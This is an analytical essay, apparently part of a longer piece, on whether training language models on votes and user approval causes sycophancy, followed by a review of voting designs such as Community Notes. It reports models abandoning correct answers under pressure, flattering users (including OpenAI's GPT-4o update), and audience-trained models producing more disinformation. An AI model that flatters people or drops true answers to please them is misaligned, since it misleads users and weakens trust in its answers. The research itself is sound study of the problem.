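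After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models rewarded for the opposite values. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. This is direct evidence that training can amplify a preference for agreement, though the effect was modest even with values chosen to produce it. Among twenty randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

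An assistant can also become more sycophantic without further training. Placing a short profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

### Sycophancy before preference training

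A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before they train it on preference pairs. If human preferences caused most sycophancy, it should appear mainly after the preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* with SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released copies from several stages of training.

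The researchers used three tests. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question after the user objects. In a test by Perez and colleagues, users describe their views on politics, philosophy or language research, and the score is how often the model agrees with them. ELEPHANT measures flattery in personal advice. The table gives each model's score before and after preference training. A higher score means the model is more sycophantic.

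| Model | Abandons correct answers | Sides with the user's opinion | Flatters in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points, and most of the sycophancy was present before preference training.

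This is strong evidence against blaming the preference stage alone, at least in these fairly small models. It is little evidence about what would happen if developers trained on human votes, because OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's developers labelled most of their pairs with an AI judge or by assuming that a larger model's answer was better. SmolLM3's pairs are variants of Tülu 3's.

Human preferences may also have influenced the earlier stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning text came from more advanced models, which had already gone through preference training. If those models had learned to flatter people, the smaller ones could have learned to do the same by imitating them.

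#### Two kinds of agreement

Other researchers have traced sycophancy to different stages of training, partly because they measured different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They distinguished between deferring to a claim stated with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and dropping an answer after the user objects.

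Every base model already deferred to claims, and gave more weight to those from a professor than to those from someone who is usually wrong. Text written by people contains plenty of deference to experts, so it isn't surprising that models learn it without anyone rating their answers. However, base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. All the models with further training changed their answers after such objections more often than their base models did.

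Yao and colleagues also show why counts of changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its initial preference for that answer. Suppose one model prefers its answer by 3 units and a claim shifts it by 2, while another prefers its answer by 1 unit and shifts by 1.5. Only the second model changes its answer, even though the claim influenced it less. Later training tends to strengthen models' initial preferences, so they can change fewer answers even when a user's opinion influences them as much as before.

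In Yang and colleagues' test, base models abandoned correct answers 59 to 78 percent of the time, far more than one would expect if base models mostly resist objections. The test used increasingly forceful rebuttals, including justifications and citations, so the models may have been deferring to those claims more than to the user's displeasure.

### When the pairs look neutral

Preference training can make a model much more sycophantic even if no one rewards a sycophantic answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent afterwards. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only about 3 points in the same model, but from a much higher starting level and with different questions and objections.

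Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of these showed a model giving in to a false objection. The explanation seems to be which model wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

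Blank and colleagues trained 15 new models on answers from different pairs of writers. The more sycophantic the preferred writer was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model became, and this ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in the results. In the clearest test, they switched which of two writers, a large model and a small one, was labeled as preferred. The model they trained abandoned correct answers 12 percent of the time before training, 35 percent after training that preferred the large model's answers, and 0.6 percent after training that preferred the small model's.

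The signal was spread thinly through the data, so removing as many as 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect. Tülu 3's original preference pairs, which came from many models, slightly reduced sycophancy, but new pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. Whether preference training increases sycophancy therefore depends heavily on which models wrote the preferred answers.

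A developer therefore can't rule out a hidden leaning in vote data by reading a sample of pairs and finding nothing objectionable. In a subreddit where the same regulars write most of the winning answers, a model might pick up more from those regulars than any single pair reveals. This is only a possibility, because thousands of people write Reddit's comments, and winning and losing comments differ much less consistently than the outputs of two language models do. Blank and colleagues found weaker effects when many models supplied the answers, and they did not test human writing.

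### Thumbs-up from users

The best-known case of training on approval going wrong in a commercial assistant is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

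The update had added a reward based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." Its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

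User approval also helped the update pass its final checks. A small group of users liked the new version in a trial, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users' response.

This is good evidence that approval can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. It doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with only those ratings removed. The person rating an answer is also the person who asked the question, so a thumbs-up is closer to a delta on r/ChangeMyView than to a Reddit score.

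Commercial training doesn't always produce this behaviour. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, adding a false claim from a supposed expert to each. GPT-4 adopted the false answer 80 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for GPT-5. The study doesn't show which changes in training caused the difference, and an assistant that resists a supposed expert's false claim may still flatter someone who asks about their marriage.

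### Approval from a simulated audience

The experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to voting because the approval came from readers rather than from the person asking a question. The researchers had two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played the audience of 20 fictional people, each with a different biography. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, the audience chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought.

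After training, the models became more popular with the audience. Human readers preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. But the models also produced more of several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the disinformation results for models trained on the audience's thoughts as well as its choices.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with disinformation, before → after |
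|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |

The abstract reports the first of these increases as 188.6 percent, which is correct but makes a rise of about three percentage points sound much larger. It also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation that came from Qwen under the other training method. The overall pattern still holds, since harmful content increased in nearly all of the comparisons. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate.

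The experiment shows that training on an audience's choices can reward unintended qualities, but not that the models learned to tell the audience what it already believed. El and Zou measured falsehoods, populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and did not compare the messages with the audience's opinions. They also used a deliberately varied audience. A version in which 16 of the 20 readers shared a view on, say, immigration would model a one-sided subreddit much better.

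### When the crowd corrects the asker

ELEPHANT, one of the tests Yang and colleagues used, relies on Reddit users' judgments as a safeguard against flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues built it to measure "social sycophancy", meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. Part of it draws on r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers comment with verdicts and vote on the comments, and the most upvoted comment normally decides the official verdict.

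As Yang and colleagues describe it, the test includes 2,000 posts where the community ruled against the poster. The model reads each post and must say who was in the wrong. If it clears the poster, the answer counts as sycophantic. Other parts of the test check whether the model offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise, and compare its answers with human-written ones.

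According to Celebi and colleagues' summary, the 11 models in the original study affirmed users far more than people did. The study also found that preferred answers in four preference datasets were more socially sycophantic than rejected ones, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the differences were small.

The crowd's verdict is a sensible standard for this purpose because thousands of strangers don't share the poster's interest in being told they were right. Their votes show that an audience can be much less indulgent than the person asking, and an assistant trained on such votes might learn to disagree with users more often.

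However, the crowd can correct the asker and still be one-sided. For example, a mother might ask whether she was wrong to expect her adult son to give part of his wages to the family. If most readers come from places where adult children keep their earnings, they may vote against her by a wide margin. Readers elsewhere might consider the son selfish. An assistant that always sided with r/AmITheAsshole's majority would get a perfect score on these 2,000 posts, even if it had only absorbed the voters' customs.

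Another part of ELEPHANT depends less on the crowd's values. It uses 1,591 posts in which the community judged the poster not at fault, and retells each from the other party's point of view. A model that finds neither person at fault has probably sided with whoever was asking. The mother's story would work just as well here, because the model could side with either her or her son without penalty, as long as it didn't tell both that they were right. This test can detect sycophancy, but it would miss an assistant that consistently favours one culture's idea of family duty.

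### Do Reddit votes reward agreement with the asker?

Among these studies, only Yang and colleagues measured Reddit preference pairs. For each of their three models, they compared the model's internal activity when it read answers that agreed with a user's stated opinion and answers that disagreed. They used the average difference as a scale for rating other texts. They then rated 1,000 random pairs from SHP, limited to pairs in which one comment's score was at least twice the other's.

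The preferred comment ranked as more sycophantic in 52.0 to 52.6 percent of pairs, depending on the model. The average difference in sycophancy was 0.006 to 0.010, compared with 0.020 to 0.025 in the pairs that developers had used to train the three models. Reddit's voters therefore seem to have very little preference for comments that agree with the asker.

This fits the conjecture that outsiders reward such agreement less than askers do, but simpler explanations exist. Many questions in SHP, such as how to store fresh basil, contain no opinion to agree with, and r/ChangeMyView requires direct replies to disagree. The scale came from questions about politics, philosophy and language research, so it may not detect agreement in threads about cooking. In OLMo 3, pushing the model's activity toward the sycophantic end of the scale barely changed its answers, which makes the scale less convincing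 for that model.

The result also has no bearing on agreement with the audience, because the scale measures only agreement with the asker. The audience could very strongly prefer its own view without that preference appearing in these numbers.

None of these studies trained an assistant on Reddit vote pairs and then measured sycophancy or agreement with an audience. Kumar and colleagues trained subreddit-conditioned models on such pairs, but they asked which answers would get more upvotes, not whether the models adopted a community's mistakes.

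#### An experiment that could tell the two apart

Researchers could extend the shuffled-label comparison from reward models to assistants. They would ask a copy trained on a community's real labels and a copy trained on shuffled ones about contested subjects, with the user sometimes agreeing with the community, sometimes disagreeing and sometimes giving no view. For the dirty pan, the share of answers that forbid soap might look like this, with invented figures:

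| Assistant | User thinks soap is fine | User gives no view | User thinks soap ruins pans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shuffled labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sycophantic | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Audience-directed | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A standard sycophancy test compares the figures within a row, so it would miss the audience-directed assistant. Comparing that assistant's row with the row for shuffled labels shows how much the votes changed the advice.

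A high figure in the last row could still mean that the regulars write better answers, or that they are right. The researchers could check by repeating the training with votes from a second community that recommends soap. If each assistant repeats its own community's advice, even when both communities' answers are equally clear and detailed, it has learned from the votes what that audience believes.

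## Voting systems that separate agreement from quality

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose corrects for agreement during training, after people have voted. Some website designers have tried to deal with the problem earlier, by changing the voting buttons or how the site counts votes. If their designs work, developers could build preference pairs from votes that depend less on agreement.

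### Hiding the downvote button

The simplest change is to remove the downvote. In the earlier model with 200 readers, this reduces the gap between equally good majority and dissenting comments from 16 points to 8.

On Tildes, a discussion site without downvotes, popular and unpopular comments can still have very different scores. In a discussion there titled *A pilot study conducted on r/politics on Reddit*, a user described a thread in which one person was getting 20 to 30 votes and another two or three. The user thought the less popular comments would probably have had negative scores on Reddit. The person who wrote them avoids negative scores on Tildes, but a developer who compared the two people's scores would give the pair of comments the same label on either site.

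#### Evidence from political subreddits

Reddit moderators can hide the downvote button by changing how their subreddit's pages look. Yarosh (2017) points out in *Down with Downvotes* that the option still exists but is invisible in the standard view.

*Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) examined whether people discuss politics differently when voting buttons disappear. The researchers collected 155 million comments posted between 2010 and April 2018 in 55 political subreddits, nine of which had changed their voting buttons. Two people labelled 4,500 comments for features such as emotional language and factual support, and the researchers trained a language model to label the rest.

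They then combined the features into three styles of discussion. Deliberative comments give reasons and evidence, civic ones appeal to a shared identity or call for specific action, and demagogic ones rely on emotion, unsupported claims and hostility between groups. One of their examples of a demagogic comment is "You socialist guys sound like superior human beings. I'm really impressed."

The researchers matched each subreddit that changed its buttons with a similar one that didn't, and estimated

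Effect = (change in the first subreddit) − (change in the second over the same period)

They also adjusted for the subreddits' moderation rules and for how deep in a thread each comment appeared.

| Change of buttons | Subreddits | Deliberative | Civic | Demagogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both to upvotes only | 7 | More | More | Less |
| Upvotes only to none | 6 | Less | Less | More |
| Both to none | 2 | Less | Less | More |

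The changes that the paper reports as percentages were fairly small. After r/politics hid its downvote button, the share of comments with factual or structured arguments rose from 47 to 49 percent, and the share with unsupported arguments fell from 11 to 9 percent. These figures are unadjusted. They also conflict with another passage in the paper, where the share of unsupported arguments in r/politics appears to be 5.8 percent when both voting buttons were available.

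Moderators chose when to hide the buttons, so hiding them may not have caused the changes. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues assume that these decisions were unrelated to how people were talking. But they report that moderators acted because people were using the buttons to show what they liked, and a community with that problem may be changing in other ways. They describe their results as mainly observational.

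The study also measured style rather than how dissenting comments scored. Some subreddits hid downvotes to create a "safe space" for their members. Discussion there could become calmer because fewer opponents take part, which would look like an improvement in this data. Still, the results with no voting buttons are a reason to be cautious about abolishing votes, since votes may encourage people to support their claims.

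#### The r/politics pilot

r/politics also tested a hidden downvote button in a pilot study that hid it at random. According to Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, the experiment, by Matias and colleagues, increased the share of commenters who hadn't been vocal in political subreddits before. This suggests that downvotes may keep some readers from commenting. However, the title of the Tildes discussion describes the pilot as finding no substantial benefits.

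The investigators said they had too little data from the pilot to draw a reliable conclusion. Participants in the Tildes discussion also pointed out that the change affected only people who saw the subreddit's custom page design. About 55 percent of users were on mobile devices and still had the button, as did anyone who had switched the custom design off.

If 55 percent of the 200 readers in the voting model can still downvote, the dissenting comment's score rises from −3 to 3.3 and the majority comment's from 13 to 15.7. The gap between them falls from 16 points to 12.4, whereas removing the button for everyone would reduce it to 8. By this estimate, the pilot could detect less than half of the full effect, even if nobody had switched off the custom design.

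Another participant argued that hiding the button only some of the time doesn't give a community's culture a chance to change. A better experiment would remove downvotes for all readers of randomly chosen subreddits and leave them off for months.

Removing downvotes may also change how much people write. In a study by Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, cited by Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, people posted and replied more after a public forum removed downvotes, and their replies became less toxic and more diverse. But the restaurant review site that Yu and colleagues studied received fewer reviews after it removed downvotes.

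#### What upvotes alone would teach

Under SHP's rules, removing downvotes could put more dissent into the data, but mostly labelled as the worse answer. To use upvotes alone as a measure of quality, a developer would need to know how many people saw each comment and how many of them already shared its view. Otherwise, a comment with few upvotes could be bad, unpopular or unseen. Removing downvotes would also take away a quick way for readers to mark an answer as false or dangerous, and that information would be missing from a reward model's training data.

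### Separate votes for quality and agreement

Less Wrong lets readers cast two separate votes on a comment, one for whether they value it and want others to see it, and one for whether they agree with it. Only the first affects the comment's position and its author's karma. The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, later adopted the same system.

Readers can vote on quality, agreement, or both, and can cast a stronger vote by holding the button down. Strong votes from users with more karma count for more, so a total of +12 can come from a dozen newcomers or a couple of established users. If users earned their karma by pleasing the majority, this weighting gives the majority's taste extra influence over the quality vote.

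Regulars in the cast-iron subreddit could use such a system to upvote the soap answer for its clear explanation while disagreeing with its advice. When the Effective Altruism Forum announced the feature, a user complained that they couldn't imagine wanting to promote a comment they strongly disagreed with. Another user replied that the complaint was itself a good example, since they disagreed with it but thought it deserved an upvote for contributing to the discussion.

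#### How closely the two votes match

Such cases seem to be exceptions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, comments' quality and agreement totals had a strong positive correlation in the system's first year. Users there have suggested several reasons, including that people may overrate comments they agree with, which is the bias the second vote was supposed to remove. People may also agree with comments because the comments are true, and true comments tend to be useful.

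The simplest reason the quality and agreement totals can rise together is that some comments have more readers. Suppose that on every comment, 60 percent of voters approve of the quality, 60 percent agree, and each voter's two answers are independent. A comment with 10 voters gets +2 on both scales, and one with 100 voters gets +20 on both. The totals match perfectly even though the two judgements are unrelated.

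A strong correlation between quality and agreement totals doesn't show that the system has failed. To judge that, researchers would need each person's votes, or at least the share of voters who both approved and agreed. They could also test whether the agreement button changes how people use the quality button by showing both to some readers and only the quality button to others. If people had been using the quality vote to express disagreement, well-argued dissent should get better quality scores from readers who have both buttons.

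#### Whether agreement should count

Some Less Wrong users think agreement should affect the ranking, because they are more willing to recommend a comment if they believe it is right. This is reasonable when someone asks a factual question. It is less helpful in an open-ended debate, where readers may learn more from a good argument for an unpopular view.

Others object that two judgements take more effort than one, or that a comment may contain several claims. If a comment says that salt cleans a pan and that soap ruins it, a reader who agrees with only the first claim has one agreement vote to cover both.

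#### Removing agreement from the label

The easiest way to turn these votes into preference pairs is to label the comment with the higher quality total as preferred. If that total still contains agreement, a developer could try to subtract it:

Adjusted quality = quality total − b × agreement total

where b is the number of extra quality points that usually go with each point of agreement. In an invented example with b = 0.4, the adjustment reverses the preference for salt.

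| Answer | Quality total | Agreement total | Adjusted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use salt, never soap | 60 | +90 | 24 |
| A little soap is fine | 40 | −30 | 52 |

This is the result we want for soap, but the same calculation could do serious harm on other questions. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia, and a correct "no" gets the votes in the first row while a fluent "yes" gets those in the second. The adjustment would rank the dangerous answer higher because it treats all agreement as bias, even when people agree with a claim because it is true.

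It would be safer to train the reward model on the quality vote and keep the agreement vote for testing. If the model gives higher scores to popular opinions among comments with the same quality total, the developer knows that agreement has had some influence on the scores. Someone would still have to check the facts to decide whether that influence is a fault.

### Counting support across camps

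Another approach gives more weight to approval from people expected to object. *Experiment*, a post on Less Wrong, proposes counting only votes from the opposing side. In a debate about the minimum wage, upvotes from people who support a minimum wage would determine how an argument against it ranks.

This resembles a delta on r/ChangeMyView, except that a whole camp decides instead of one person. It would discourage people from writing only for their allies, but they could win votes by conceding most of the argument. One reader objected that many discussions don't have two opposing sides.

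#### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), uses a more flexible version of this idea. Contributors write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's builders says the team wanted notes that people who normally disagree would find helpful.

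Allen, Martel and Rand studied the system in 2022, when it was called Birdwatch, and found that contributors' politics predicted their judgements far better than the content of the posts and notes did. Contributors were more likely to rate a note unhelpful if someone from the other political side had written it. A simple count of ratings would therefore favour whichever side had more raters.

X's algorithm uses the formula

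Predicted rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user · f_note

*Community Notes by X* gives the ratings as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_user is higher for people who rate notes generously. f_user and f_note place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, with opposite signs for opposite sides. Their product raises the predicted rating when they share a side and lowers it when they don't.

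i_note is the helpfulness that remains after the formula has accounted for generosity and shared viewpoint. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), X shows a note publicly if its i_note is at least 0.4.

The algorithm infers viewpoints from which people rate notes alike, without being told who is on the left or right. It chooses all the numbers together to keep the prediction errors small. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the algorithm also penalises large values, so that a few ratings don't affect the estimates too much.

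#### A note that loses despite more support

Suppose ten equally generous people rate two notes. Eight belong to camp A, with f_user = 1, and two to camp B, with f_user = −1. Everyone in camp A rates the first note helpful, and everyone in camp B rates it not helpful. For the second note, half of each camp chooses helpful and half somewhat helpful. If μ is 0.2 and we ignore the penalty on large values, the results are:

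| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating in camp A | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average rating in camp B | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ten ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| f_note | 0.50 | 0 |
| i_note | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Shown publicly? | No | Yes |

The first note has the higher average, but all its support comes from one camp. The formula reproduces camp A's ratings as 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and camp B's as 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. In effect, it weights the two camps equally despite their different sizes, so the larger camp can't decide the result by size alone.

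However, the score doesn't depend on which camp is right. Suppose a third note corrects a false belief that camp A holds. If all of camp A rejects it and all of camp B finds it helpful, its f_note is −0.5 and its i_note is again 0.30. X would hide this correct note, as it hides the one-sided first note, but would show a false note that both camps find helpful.

#### Evidence from X

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares notes from before and after February 28, 2022, when this algorithm replaced a simple majority rule. The study credits the change with reducing polarisation. This is hard to establish because Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days earlier, and people may have started writing about subjects that divided them less along the usual lines.

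The same paper describes filters that X applies before it estimates the formula. A note needs at least five ratings, and a rater must have submitted at least ten. X also removes raters who systematically diverge from the group's consensus. This may stop careless or malicious people from distorting the results, but it could also exclude the dissenters whose approval is supposed to count.

The formula's single scale of viewpoints may be another weakness. If the scale captures only left and right, it can't account for a dispute that divides people in some other way, and the larger group could raise i_note by outnumbering its opponents. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) extends the model to two dimensions to test whether one is enough.

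Most Community Notes never appear publicly. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and suggests that note writers may lose interest if most of their notes go unseen. This would fit the finding that commenters on news sites wrote less after getting no votes.

Researchers can study the hidden notes because X publishes its data and algorithm. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7 percent of X's decisions about whether notes were helpful, not helpful or in need of more ratings. This confirms that outsiders can run the algorithm correctly, but not that its decisions are right. A hidden note may be accurate but disputed, or it may be wrong, redundant or short of ratings. Experts would have to judge a random sample of hidden notes, without seeing the ratings, to estimate how many are useful.

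Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads that also looks for contributors with different views. Social Media Today reports that X has considered downvotes on replies, adjusted for voters' political leanings. Twitter tested reply downvotes in 2021 without that adjustment. The newer version is meant to push down junk and misleading replies without silencing dissent, which is much closer to Reddit's problem than fact-checking is.

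#### From notes to preference pairs

A developer could pair two notes on the same post and label the one with the higher i_note as preferred. X had about 1.28 million notes on 738,000 posts by October 2024, or 1.7 per post, so many posts have only one note and provide no pair. Most notes add facts to someone else's claim, so they may teach a model little about giving advice or answering open questions.

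*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses i_note to judge AI writing, comparing notes written by people, by AI and by both together. It also calculates a score for each version of a collaborative note. Pairs of versions could be especially useful because they concern the same post and often much the same facts. But if different people rate them at different times, a developer would still need to check that the difference in scores comes from the wording.

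Using this method on Reddit would require individual votes, which Reddit doesn't publish. Reddit could run it internally, but users would need to vote on enough of the same comments to reveal their viewpoints. The method would also need to account for herding.

Even then, the method works only if dissenters stay and vote. If everyone left in the cast-iron subreddit upvotes salt and downvotes soap, the data contain no second camp, so the algorithm treats the regulars' shared belief as quality. With upvotes coded as 1, downvotes as 0 and μ again at 0.2, the salt answer gets an i_note of 0.8 and the soap answer gets −0.2. To avoid this, Reddit would have to bring in voters from outside the subreddit, who may know less about cast iron.
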